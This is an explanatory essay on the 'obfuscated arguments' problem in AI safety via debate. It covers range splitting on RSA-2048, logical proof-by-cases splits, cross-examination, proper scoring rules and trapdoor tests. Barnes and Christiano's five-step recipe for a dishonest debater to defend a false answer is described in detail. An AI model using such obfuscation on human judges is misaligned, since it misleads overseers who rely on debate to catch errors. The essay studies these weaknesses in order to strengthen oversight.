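Factoring could turn out to be easy even if P and NP are different, that is, even if some problems with easily checked solutions have no polynomial-time algorithm. A proof that they are different would show that the hardest problems in NP, called NP-complete, are intractable, but factoring is probably not one of them. Whether or not n has a divisor greater than 1 and at most a, the answer has a short proof, which is the divisor itself if there is one and the complete list of n's prime factors if there isn't. Researchers generally doubt that NP-complete problems have short proofs for both answers, so the Maryland slides conclude that factoring is unlikely to be NP-complete.

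Calling a single number intractable to factor is also technically imprecise. A very short program that prints the factors of RSA-2048 certainly exists, but somebody would have to know the factors to write it. The precise assumption is that no feasible algorithm can factor the product of two randomly chosen n-digit primes, except with a tiny probability, once n is large. For RSA-2048 itself, the argument depends on whether the two debaters can find the factors with the methods and computing power they have.

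A large quantum computer would change this, because it could run Shor's algorithm, which factors numbers in polynomial time. Schneier on Security's *Factoring 2048-bit Numbers Using 20 Million Qubits* (2019) reported a theoretical estimate that a quantum computer with 20 million qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. The largest machines at the time had 50 to 100 qubits. Both figures are now dated, and the estimate depended on the algorithm and error correction assumed. But if the debaters had a machine that could factor numbers of this size, the honest one could name the false half in every round. Using longer numbers would help the dishonest debater only for a while, because the algorithm's running time grows slowly with their length. The dishonest debater would do better to base its argument on some other hard problem.

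### Errors that must exist

There are many other problems to choose from. The complexity class TFNP (total function problems in NP) consists of search problems that always have a solution, where checking a proposed solution is easy but finding one may be hard. *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions* (Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2018) lists factoring as a member that researchers believe to be hard.

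Another member uses the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Take a small program that assigns one of 2ⁿ − 1 outputs to each of 2ⁿ inputs. Two inputs must get the same output, and anyone who has such a pair can prove it by running the program on both. But with n = 1,000, there are too many inputs to try them all, and the principle doesn't show where a matching pair is. A dishonest debater could claim that all the outputs are different and defend this by splitting the possible pairs of inputs into groups, just as it splits the possible factors of RSA-2048. The honest debater would know just from counting that one of the groups contains a matching pair.

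Goldberg and Papadimitriou also study a problem they call Wrong Proof, which is very close to the honest debater's task. The input is a small circuit (in effect, a short program) that outputs line j of a formal proof when given the number j. The proof has 2ⁿ lines, too many to read, but anyone can quickly check whether a given line follows from the earlier lines it cites. Two of the lines contradict each other. Correct steps in a consistent logical system can't lead to a contradiction, so at least one line must be wrong, and the task is to find one.

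In the RSA-2048 debate, the honest debater's proof that the number is composite contradicts the dishonest debater's argument that it has no factors. The dishonest debater can also produce any part of its enormous argument on request, as the circuit does.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou construct false proofs that work much like range splitting. They start with a search problem that must have a solution and build a long formal "proof" that it has none. They point out that writing a faulty proof of this is trivial, so they also require that anyone who finds an error in it can efficiently recover a solution. Their construction goes through the candidates in order and claims at each stage that none of the candidates so far is a solution. These claims can become false only at a candidate that is a solution. Range splitting divides the candidates into halves instead, but its only false leaves are also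 the ones that deny an actual factor.

Wrong Proof is also at least as hard as factoring. Goldberg and Papadimitriou note that factoring is one of the problems that can be translated into Wrong Proof, so a fast way to find the error in any such proof would also be a fast way to factor numbers.

The honest debater is worse off than someone trying to solve Wrong Proof, who can look at the lines in any order and start again after a dead end. The debater follows a single path and can't go back, so its first wrong choice decides the debate. But Wrong Proof concerns formal proofs, in which a computer can check every line and a contradiction guarantees an error. In a debate about physics or medicine, the judge has to decide whether each step is sound, and the debaters may disagree about whether there is an error at all.

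## Splitting any false claim by a fact nobody knows

Range splitting needs a number that is hard to factor, and few debates are about such numbers. In an appendix to their post, Barnes and Christiano give a second version of the example, in formal logic. It works for any false claim, as long as the dishonest debater can find enough propositions whose truth neither side knows.

### Four claims, one of them false

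Logicians write P ⇒ Q for "if P, then Q", and count it as false only when P is true and Q is false. P need not have anything to do with Q, although "if" suggests a connection in ordinary speech. For example, "If Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" counts as true because Paris isn't in Spain.

Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. It picks a proposition A that both debaters consider as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

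1. A
2. A ⇒ F

The claims A and A ⇒ F together imply F. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is true if and only if A is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and each has a 50% chance of being the false one.

If the honest debater challenges A, the dishonest debater picks another proposition, B, with even odds of being true, and supports A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. If the honest debater challenges A ⇒ F instead, the dishonest debater picks a proposition C and supports A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). Both steps are valid because the second claim in each pair is that the first is enough to establish the disputed claim.

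The table shows when each of the four leaves is true. "Either" means that the proposition's truth makes no difference.

| A | B | C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
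| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

Suppose first that A is true. An arrow pointing to a true proposition is true, so both leaves that support A are true. A ⇒ F is false, because A is true and F is not. If C is true, then C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) has a true premise and a false conclusion, so it is false. The last leaf has that false statement as its premise, so it is true. If C is false, then C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) is true, and the last leaf is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion.

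Suppose that A is false. Then A ⇒ F is true, and so are both leaves that support it. If B is true, B ⇒ A is false and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is true. If B is false, B ⇒ A is true and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A is false.

So exactly one leaf is false in every case. If A, B and C are independent, each row of the table has probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

Barnes and Christiano ask only that each proposition have a 50% chance of being true, which isn't quite enough. Suppose the dishonest debater used A again in place of C. Whenever A ⇒ F is false, A is true, so the false leaf below it would always be A ⇒ (A ⇒ F), and the honest debater would know which leaf to choose. C must have a 50% chance of being true given that A is true, and B must have a 50% chance of being true given that A is false. B and C need not be independent of each other, and can even be the same proposition,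 because only one of them ever affects which leaf is false.

### Proof by cases

The claim (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A has a much simpler equivalent. It is true whenever A is true. When A is false, it is true only if B ⇒ A is false, which means that B is true. So it says the same as "A or B", or in other words "if B is false, then A". The dishonest debater is therefore supporting A with these two claims:

- If B is true, then A.
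- If B is false, then A.

This is a proof by cases, a standard method in mathematics, and it doesn't require anyone to know which case is true. A well-known example shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, meaning equal to a fraction of whole numbers. The square root of 2 is irrational, and we raise it to the power √2. If the result is rational, we have our example. If it is irrational, we raise it to the power √2 again, which gives (√2)² = 2, which is rational, so we have our example in this case too.

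The dishonest debater applies the same method to a false conclusion. The claim about the case that actually holds must then be false, while the other claim is trivially true because its condition isn't met.

The opening split has this form too. Since F is false, asserting A amounts to saying "if A is false, then F". We can therefore rewrite all four leaves as statements about cases:

- If A and C are true, then F.
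- If A is true and C is false, then F.
- If A is false and B is true, then F.
- If A and B are false, then F.

Each leaf is the claim that F holds if the unknown facts turn out a particular way. F is false however they turn out, so the false leaf is the one that matches the actual facts. If A is true and C is false, for example, the flaw is in the second leaf of this list. A debater who knew the truth values could locate the flaw, but the dishonest debater doesn't need to know them because it makes the same pair of claims whatever they are.

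Each further split adds a condition and halves the chance that a given leaf is false. After *k* splits, that chance is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million after 20. Barnes and Christiano point out that the dishonest debater can keep splitting until the chance is as small as it likes.

Splitting claims this way takes little work because, as with range splitting, the dishonest debater only has to build the path that the debate follows. With 20 levels of splits, that path takes 20 splits, 40 claims and 20 unknown facts. The complete tree has about a million leaves, and using a new fact for every split in it would take 1,048,575 facts, but the debater could also use the same 20 facts on every path.

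The dishonest debater can also split a claim into more than two cases. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse a simple model in which one of *q* subclaims is false and neither debater can do better than guess which one. A randomly chosen subclaim is then false with probability 1/*q*, and this probability falls to 1/*q*² after a second round of the same kind.

A could be supported more simply by B and B ⇒ A, which together imply it. But if A were true and B false, a false claim would be supporting a true one, and an honest debater that had wrongly challenged A would get a second chance. With the more complicated pair, both supporting claims are true whenever A is, so a wrong challenge is final, as it was for 8051.

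Checking leaves at random doesn't help much either, because a proof by cases fails if even one leaf in a million is false. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of human judgments needed to find a flawed subclaim. They assume that a debate protocol can ask for the judge's verdict on a claim but can't use any information about how the judge reaches it. If the best way to decompose a claim is to split it repeatedly into two parts that must both be true, the bound grows like 2ᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. Up to a constant factor, that is as many judgments as checking every leaf.

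### Where the factoring example fits

Range splitting is also a division into cases. For 8051, F is the claim that no number from 2 to 89 divides it, and the first unknown fact is whether its smaller prime factor is above 45. The two cases are then:

- If the smaller factor is at most 45, then there is no factor from 2 to 89.
- If the smaller factor is above 45, then there is no factor from 2 to 89.

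The first amounts to the claim that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 45. Its condition contradicts its conclusion, so it can be true only if the condition is false. The second likewise amounts to the claim that 8051 has no factor from 46 to 89. The dishonest debater made these same two claims in the first round.

The later rounds split the claim by whether the factor is above 67, above 78, and so on. The seven answers that identify 83 in a binary search are also the address of the false leaf. If the dishonest debater splits by binary digits instead of by size, each unknown fact is one digit of the smaller prime, and the address is that prime written in binary.

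Long calculations have the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues split the claim that every step of a calculation is correct into two claims, one about each half of the steps, and keep halving until each claim covers a single step. For a calculation with about a million steps, reaching a single step takes 20 splits. If exactly one step is wrong, the address of the flaw is that step's number in binary. A debater that inserted the error deliberately would know this number, but one that made an honest mistake might not.

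The formal-logic version is more general than range splitting but gives a weaker guarantee. In the RSA example, all the unknown facts describe a single number, and the reduction to factoring shows that nobody can find them all without factoring it. The formal-logic example assumes that neither debater can settle the propositions A, B and C, which may be unrelated.

A debater might well know some of these facts. Suppose there are 20 splits and the honest debater knows the relevant fact at 17 of them. It then has to guess only three times, so its chance of reaching the false leaf is one in eight instead of about one in a million. Adding splits therefore protects the dishonest debater only if they depend on facts its opponent can't determine.

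### The recipe in ordinary language

In logic, A can be any statement that is equally likely to be true or false, such as "the number of people in Lisbon right now is even". In a real debate, the honest debater could win every time by challenging the claim that A implies F. Someone who hears that A implies F expects A to be a reason for believing F, and an even number of people in Lisbon isn't a reason for believing that 8051 is prime.

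Barnes and Christiano's recipe for debates in ordinary language therefore asks for subclaims that bear on the answer:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
3. Make sure it is substantial enough that you could use it to support your answer if you were allowed to assume it, even if it is actually false.
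4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer.

The dishonest debater then repeats this for whichever of the two claims its opponent challenges. A footnote explains the logic of the second step. A debater whose answer is A can choose a proposition B that is equally likely to be true or false, and use the subclaim "if A is false, then B is false", which is equivalent to B ⇒ A. This subclaim is certainly true if A is true. If A is false, it is true exactly when B is false, which is half the time.

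Suppose a subclaim is certain to be true if the answer is right and 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. Learning that the subclaim is true is then evidence for the answer, and someone who was undecided should now consider the answer twice as likely to be right as wrong. If a second subclaim with the same odds given the first also turns out to be true, the ratio becomes four to one, and after ten such subclaims it is about a thousand to one.

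Whenever the honest debater challenges an implication, the dishonest one may assume the subclaim and look for another to add. According to Barnes and Christiano, after many rounds the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has many relevant false claims it may assume. With enough of those, it can easily argue for a false answer. It is vulnerable only if every subclaim it has been allowed to assume is true, because then the last implication must be false.

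An older trick in the same experiments had a similar form. Barnes told Filan that a dishonest debater would claim some X, and claim that X implies its answer, while leaving the meaning of X vague. The debater gave X a weak, easily defended meaning if the opponent challenged X, and a stronger meaning if the opponent challenged the implication. In an obfuscated argument, X can have a clear, fixed meaning, but the debaters don't know whether it is true.

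### An illustration with traffic lights

Here is an invented example. A town has put traffic lights on Mill Street, and the question is whether they have made bus journeys longer. Both debaters have seen data from hundreds of similar junctions and are confident that they have. They can't explain this pattern to the judge in a convincing way, and they have no measurements from Mill Street. The dishonest debater says that the journeys are no longer than before, and makes two claims:

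- Traffic now waits less at the junction.
- If traffic waits less at the junction, the bus journeys are no longer than before.

Both sound sensible. If the journeys have in fact got longer, either the waits at the junction haven't got shorter, or they have and the buses lose the time elsewhere. The honest debater considers these two possibilities about equally likely.

If the honest debater challenges the first claim, the dishonest debater replies that fewer cars have used the street since the lights went in, and that fewer cars mean shorter waits. If the honest debater challenges the second claim instead, the dishonest debater can assume that the waits are shorter. It then adds that buses lose no time at the stop just past the lights, and that if they lose no time at either place, the whole journey takes no longer. The debate could now reach any of four claims, and the honest debater has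 little reason to prefer one over another. To the judge, this looks like an ordinary disagreement about cars and bus stops.

The traffic example doesn't match the logic exactly, because waits could be shorter thanks to well-timed lights even if just as many cars use the street. In that case, the false claim "fewer cars have used the street" supports a true claim about waiting times. An honest debater that wrongly challenged the true claim could still end up at a false leaf and win.

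How much this matters depends on the word "probably" in the recipe's second step. Suppose each subclaim is true 50% of the time when the claim it supports is false, and 90% of the time when that claim is true, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Suppose also that the honest debater always challenges the subclaim and never the implication. If *p* is the chance that the claim now in dispute is false, the chance for the next one is

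0.5 × *p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*).

This starts at 1 and settles at one in six within a few rounds. If the subclaims are true 99% of the time when the claims they support are true, it settles at one in 51. The dishonest debater still wins most debates, but it can't reduce its opponent's chances to almost nothing by adding rounds. To do that, it needs subclaims that are always true when the claims they support are true. Range splitting provides these automatically, but they are harder to find in ordinary subjects.

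### Choosing facts that give nothing away

The odds in the recipe have to be right for someone who already knows that the answer is false, as both debaters do. That limits the choice of subclaims, because whatever convinced the debaters may also reveal which subclaims are false. If the debaters on Mill Street were confident because they had watched the queues at the junction grow, the honest one would know to challenge the claim about waiting times. Fermat's test suits a dishonest debater because it proves that a factor exists without showing how large it is.

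The dishonest debater therefore needs a subclaim that would support its answer, but the evidence against that answer must have almost no bearing on the subclaim. These requirements conflict, because the more closely a subclaim is connected to the answer, the more likely it is that a debater who knows the answer is false can also tell whether the subclaim is false. A claim about Lisbon's population, for example, easily meets the second requirement but fails the first.

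The facts also have to stay uncertain as the debate goes on. In most subjects the facts are related, so settling a few often settles others. The dishonest debater can also run out of cases. In the Mill Street example, once it has dealt with the junction and the bus stop, its next subclaim might be that buses lose no time on the rest of the route. If buses lose no time at any of these places, their journeys can't be longer, so the implication is certainly true. The honest debater then knows that if either new claim is false, it is the subclaim.

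### What the judge can do with a leaf

In the debates about 8051 and RSA-2048, an honest debater wins if it reaches the false leaf, because the judge can check that leaf with one division.

If nobody can settle the propositions used to split the claim, the honest debater may not benefit even from a lucky guess that leads it to the false leaf. Suppose that leaf is "if A and C are true, then F". To show that it is false, the honest debater would have to show that A and C are both true, which it can't do. It would also have to convince the judge that F is false, which is what the debate was about. It can honestly say only that the leaf has some chance of being false. After 20 splits that chance is one in a million, so the debaters hardly disagree about the leaf. Barnes and Christiano describe a debate about RSA-2048 that ends the same way, with one debater calling the final statement correct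 and the other calling it very probably correct.

The leaves about Mill Street are somewhere in between. The debaters can't work out how many cars use the street, however much computing power they have, but somebody could go there and count them. If the judge can order one such measurement at the end, an honest debater that guesses well can still win. The difficulty is choosing which of many possible measurements to ask for.

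### Whether the recipe works for every claim

The logical result is proved, but the proof assumes a supply of facts with even odds. For debates in ordinary language, the only evidence is informal and comes from the physics questions.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the computational complexity of debate, raises a further doubt. The argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but the commenter thinks it may often be hard, and that people may be able to tell when it is hard. The commenter mentions a system that translates a language it has learned only from texts in that language. It can't easily justify its translations step by step, but a false translation might soon contradict itself.

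A reply suggests that weaker versions of the problem are common. If the task is to find the best of something, a debater can offer its best answer so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Giving the opponent more resources may then be enough to expose the mistake. Factoring is different because there is an enormous gap between having nothing and having a factor.

Barnes later became less certain about the recipe, writing in 2025 that it might well not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. The formal example has no such structure because it treats the unknown facts as unrelated coin flips. People who understand a subject usually know how its facts are connected, so learning that an answer is false may change their beliefs about many of the subclaims at once.

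Small shifts wouldn't help the honest debater enough, because its errors compound over the rounds, as they do with RSA-2048. Even if it picked the false claim 90% of the time at each split, it would reach the false leaf in only about 12% of debates with 20 splits.

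## What questioning and scoring the liar can reveal

A dishonest debater that doesn't know a factor of 8051 can't reveal one in its answers or its activations. It can also easily stay consistent, because all its claims follow from a single false one, that 8051 is prime.

The liar misstates how confident it is. It says that the number has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 89, although it knows that one of these claims is false and doesn't know which. An honest statement would give each claim a chance of about 50%. Whether debate rules can exploit this depends on whether the judge can ever check the difference.

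### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes's team first used questioning against the older trick of supporting an answer with a vague claim. In their example, a debate about the primes up to 20, the dishonest debater claims that there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10". If this range includes 5, the claim is true, since 5 and 7 are prime, but the debater counts 5 twice, having already included it in the 3 primes up to 5. If the range starts at 6, the debater counts nothing twice, but the claim is false because 7 is the only prime left. The debater would like to use the first meaning when its opponent challenges the claim and the second when its opponent challenges the addition.

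One remedy is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of it. The opponent can later question that copy, which has seen nothing since and doesn't know which branch the debate has taken. Under the 2019 rules, the opponent could ask the same question, of up to 200 characters, about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it liked.

The copy therefore has to say what "between 5 and 10" means without knowing which meaning will be useful. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater challenges the part of the argument that this answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge two answers that contradict each other. The debaters are copies of the same model and share activations, so, as Barnes told Filan, the honest debater should know which answer to expect before it chooses a branch.

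Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. She gave this up because nobody could list all the claims in such a large tree of possible arguments. A saved copy creates much the same commitment, but debaters only have to spell out the points someone asks about.

The team most needed to question a copy of the dishonest debater in the physics debates. In one of them, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the water need not spill over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, the total displacement stays the same. This was hard to explain to the judge within the 250-character limit, but asking the copy whether it meant to include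 the air is much shorter.

People can't save copies of themselves, so for experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano suggest having a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answer the question instead. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean.

Barnes and colleagues worried that the rule might make training AI systems unstable. A dishonest debater does best when its copies agree with each other but its opponent, which is another copy of the same model, can't predict them. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical, teammates must show the same hand, and no team can plan in secret. They thought that such a game has no equilibrium, meaning no stable pair of strategies for training to settle on.

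In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can settle from the class PSPACE to NEXP, whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Suppose the debaters disagree about a calculation that takes exponentially many steps and uses more memory than the judge can read. The dishonest debater claims a wrong result and describes the contents of the memory halfway through. This description has to be vague, and exponentially many contents may fit it, so the honest debater can't tell which half of the calculation to challenge. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate for any single digit of the memory at any step. The copy's most likely answers together form one complete record of the calculation, which must contain a wrong step because the claimed result is wrong.

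The proof again assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power, because the debater has to find the wrong step in an exponentially long record. Cross-examination only guarantees that the record doesn't change during the search.

### Why the copy can't reveal the factor

In the debate about 8051, the dishonest debater's claims are already clear. Suppose the honest debater asks a copy of that debater from the opening round whether 8051 has a factor from 2 to 45. The copy says no, and it gives the same answer for 46 to 89 and any other range. These answers never contradict each other, because they would all be correct if 8051 were prime.

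The honest debater could also ask the copy about single numbers, but it can check each one itself with one division. Asking is therefore no faster than searching for the factor, which is hopeless for a 617-digit number.

Even a copy that answered every question truthfully would be of little use. It would admit that 8051 is composite, which the honest debater already knows, and that it can't tell which half contains the factor. Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to what it means, but it can't reveal a fact about the number that the debater doesn't know.

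The same limit applies in ordinary language. In the Mill Street example, a copy could be vague about whether "traffic now waits less" refers to the average wait or the wait at rush hour, and questioning would settle that. Both debaters would then have a clear claim about rush-hour waits, but neither would know whether it was true.

The debate rules already included cross-examination when Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, and they wrote that the rules did not solve the problem. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists cross-examination among several debate protocols that all fall short in some way. It also identifies an open problem: whether cross-examination could be added to prover-estimator debate, a later design, without losing that design's protection against obfuscated arguments.

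### Scoring stated probabilities

The dishonest debater's false confidence looks like a better target. Barnes and Christiano wanted debaters to state probabilities when uncertain, but found that simply declaring a winner would reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

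They therefore proposed to train debaters to maximise their expected score under a proper scoring rule, one that gives a debater the best average score when it states what it really believes. In the logarithmic version, a debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the judge finds. If the claim in the example is true, the dishonest debater scores ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, more than the honest one. If the claim is false, the honest debater scores ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, more than the dishonest one. On average the honest debater comes out ahead by

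0.02 × 5.3 − 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.086.

A debater's lead is measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. A lead of one nat means the debater gave the actual outcome e ≈ 2.72 times the probability its opponent did, and a lead of two nats means e² ≈ 7.4 times. One bit, the more familiar unit, is about 0.69 nats.

In general, if a claim is false with probability p and the dishonest debater states q, an honest debater that states p has an expected lead of

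p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so overconfidence always worsens the average score.

In an argument with seven levels of splits, like the one for 8051, an honest debater that always guesses reaches the false leaf with probability 1/128. If the dishonest debater puts that probability at one in a million, it gains about 0.008 nats when the leaf is true, but the honest debater gains about 9 nats when the leaf is false, enough to make up for more than 1,100 of those small losses. The honest debater's expected advantage is about 0.06 nats per debate.

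For an argument this small, scoring works. The dishonest debater still has the better score in 127 of 128 debates on average, but a thousand debates would almost certainly include some false leaves, and the honest debater would come out ahead overall. The advantage shrinks quickly with every further split, though:

| Chance that the claim is false | Chance the dishonest debater states | Honest debater's expected advantage, in nats |
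|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | one in a million | 6.2 |
| 1/128 | one in a million | 0.06 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | about 10⁻⁵ |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁶⁰ | about 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2⁻⁵¹² | 2⁻⁵³² | about 10⁻¹⁵³ |

The first row shows the opening split, where the dishonest debater is far too confident. But the judge can't settle a claim about half of all possible factors, only a claim about one number, and by the time the debate reaches a single number, the two debaters agree almost completely.

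In the fourth row, the dishonest debater understates the risk by a factor of a million, but this hardly matters. A false leaf turns up about once in a trillion debates, so the chance that one appears in a billion training debates is less than one in a thousand. Without a false leaf, every debate ends with a tiny gain for the dishonest side, so nothing in training corrects the estimate. This also assumes a judge who never makes mistakes, which is realistic for a division. In physics, if a judge were wrong about one leaf in a thousand, those errors would hide the difference between 2⁻⁴⁰ and 2⁻⁶⁰.

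Another of the 2020 rules slightly weakens the honest debater's position. To stop debaters from repeating the same question forever, Barnes and Christiano make a debater give up a small part of its score to choose the next branch. If neither side will do this, the debate ends. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater that knows where the mistake is can give up points several times, because it wins them back when it reaches the mistake. A debater attacking a correct argument never recovers its points.

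An honest debater that has to guess is in much the same position. With seven choices and an expected advantage of 0.06 nats, it breaks even only if each choice deducts less than 0.009 nats. With 40 choices and an advantage of 10⁻¹¹ nats, almost any deduction would make it better off not looking for the flaw.

### Stating that the claims can't all be true

These calculations treat every claim separately, so they leave out the honest debater's most certain belief, that 8051 is not prime. The honest debater gives "no factor from 2 to 45" and "no factor from 46 to 89" a 50% chance each. Someone who took the two claims to be independent would multiply these probabilities and conclude that 8051 has a 25% chance of being prime, but the honest debater is confident that the chance is practically zero.

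Barnes and Christiano deal with this by conditioning. When a debater poses several questions and answers them, both sides must answer each later question assuming that the debater's earlier answers are right. The honest debater can now give the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and the second a 0% chance if the first is true. Multiplying these gives 0%, the correct probability that both are true.

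This seems to help the honest debater, which no longer needs to guess which claim is false. It can challenge the second claim and be sure of its position. In the next round the dishonest debater splits 46–89 into 46–67 and 68–89, and the honest debater again challenges the second part. If it always does this, the range narrows from 68–89 to 79–89, 85–89, 88–89 and finally 89. The disputed claim is then that 89 is not a factor, assuming that no number from 2 to 88 is, and the honest debater gives this claim no chance of being true.

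The judge divides 8051 by 89 and gets 90 with a remainder of 41, so 89 is not a factor. The honest debater was still right, because 83 is a factor and the assumption is therefore false. But the judge could learn this only by checking the smaller numbers too. If the judge ignored the assumption and scored the answer anyway, the honest debater would lose infinitely many nats for assigning zero probability to something true. If the judge discarded the answer, nobody would gain anything.

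Conditioning does make the scores add up correctly over the whole argument. Suppose the dishonest debater says it is 99% sure of its answer and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 128 leaves, while the honest debater considers each leaf equally likely to be the false one. If the judge checked the leaves in order until one proved false, the honest debater's total lead would be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, wherever the false leaf was. If the judge checks only one leaf at random, the honest debater's expected lead is about 0.03 nats. The judge can therefore measure the dishonest debater's overconfidence in full, but doing so takes as long as checking the argument.

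### Testing the ability the argument relies on

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving proposed another approach in 2024. When the dishonest debater denies that a range contains a factor, it implies that it can tell whether one is there. The honest debater can test this by asking about a number whose factors the honest debater already knows.

Suppose the debate is about 8051. The honest debater multiplies two primes, say 61 and 89, to get 5429. It then asks a fresh copy of the dishonest debater, which hasn't seen the debate, whether 5429 has a factor from 38 to 73. If the copy says no, as the dishonest debater did for every range of 8051, the honest debater can show that 61 is a factor, and the judge can check this with one division. The debate can also continue with 5429 in place of 8051. The honest debater then picks the right half in every round, because it knows where the factor is.

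The test works the same way with RSA-2048. The honest debater multiplies two large primes it chose, so it knows the product's factors, which the copy can't feasibly find.

A copy that guesses will pass half of the tests, but the honest debater can repeat them, and twenty correct guesses in a row would happen only about once in a million attempts. A copy that reliably answered correctly could factor RSA-2048, and so could the honest debater, which is an equally capable copy of the same model.

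Using a number the honest debater made itself also removes the weakness of scoring. The judge can't determine which half of RSA-2048's range contains a factor, but it can do so for the new number as soon as the honest debater reveals the primes. If the copy claimed that a range had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor, and the honest debater was certain that it did, the honest debater would immediately gain about 13.8 nats.

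For this to work, the copy must be unable to recognise the test. If RSA-2048 has two primes of 1,024 binary digits each and the honest debater used a much smaller prime in its test, the copy might notice and truthfully say that it didn't know the answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore require that the honest debater can make a question together with its hidden answer, which they call a trapdoor, and that the copy can't tell such questions from those that normally come up.

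### When the copy says "I don't know"

A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know" even if it couldn't recognise the test. That answer would be true, so the honest debater would have caught no lie. When scored, it is equivalent to answering 50%, and the copy loses only 0.69 nats. The reader added that a debater that knew the factors of the original number would notice that it didn't know those of the new one, and could behave differently.

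A debater that can't answer for the new number might still be able to answer for a particular number such as RSA-2048. Jevons knew the factors of 8,616,460,799, presumably because he had multiplied them himself, but he could have failed a test with somebody else's number. A dishonest debater could likewise claim to know something special about RSA-2048.

Brown-Cohen and Irving replied that one would need an argument linking the difficulty of the two problems. Then, if a copy kept saying "I don't know" about similar numbers, that would be evidence that the dishonest debater couldn't know the answer for the original number. They couldn't make the protocol work because they didn't know how to define this similarity both precisely and usefully. They said they expected to publish a different protocol with better properties soon, and about a year later Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator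 debate.

### Problems for which nobody can make a test

Brown-Cohen and Irving also found problems for which the honest debater can't make any test. Their counterexample uses a cryptographic hash function, a program that turns its input into a scrambled string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the output from an input, but nobody knows a feasible way to find an input that produces a chosen output.

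Suppose the function takes two strings of n binary digits, x and w, and returns n digits. Each problem is a string x, and solving it means finding a w that makes the output a fixed string, such as all zeros. Checking a given w takes one run of the function, but finding one that works takes about 2ⁿ attempts. Cryptocurrencies use an easier version of this task, called proof of work.

To make a test, the honest debater needs an x for which it already knows a suitable w. With factoring, it could create a problem with a known answer by multiplying two primes. Here, if it chooses x and w first, the output is effectively random and will almost never be all zeros. Finding even one suitable pair is as hard as solving the original problem.

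A small change makes the test possible again. The problem now consists of two strings, x and y, and the task is to find a w for which the function outputs y. The honest debater can choose x and w at random, run the function on them, and use the output as y. Nobody who hasn't seen w can feasibly distinguish this y from a random string. Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that the freedom to choose the output makes the test possible. Researchers use a similar freedom to hide solutions in other hard problems, for instance by choosing a network's connections so that it contains a large group of points all linked to one another.

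A dishonest debater could also use the version with all zeros. When w has n digits, a solution exists only about 63% of the time, so the debaters couldn't be sure of one. But if w is ten digits longer, there are about a thousand solutions on average, and at least one almost certainly exists. The dishonest debater can then claim that there is none and split the possible strings by their first digit, then their second, and so on. For roughly the first ten rounds, the honest debater can expect solutions on both sides. After that it has to guess, and it can't make a test to show that its opponent is guessing too.

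Brown-Cohen and Irving considered ruling out such problems by requiring that whenever a question can come up in a debate, its opposite comes up about as often. The honest debater could then easily make tests by picking any x and any proposed solution w and checking whether w works. If it did, the debater would ask the original question, and if it didn't, the opposite question, for which w is a solution.

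However, the opposite of an easy question can be very hard. For example, it is easy to find out whether a network has a route of at most k steps between two points, but finding a route of more than k steps that never visits a point twice is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving rejected the requirement because debaters would have to answer questions that are intractable for them.

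With ordinary questions, you can rarely start from a known answer and construct a question to fit it. To test a debater's claim about waiting times on Mill Street, the honest side would need a similar street with measured waits that the copy had never seen. It can't calculate such a test case, as it can by multiplying two primes. Even if it found one and the copy said it didn't know the answer, the dishonest debater could reply, perhaps correctly, that Mill Street is different.

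## Telling the liar's argument from a long honest one

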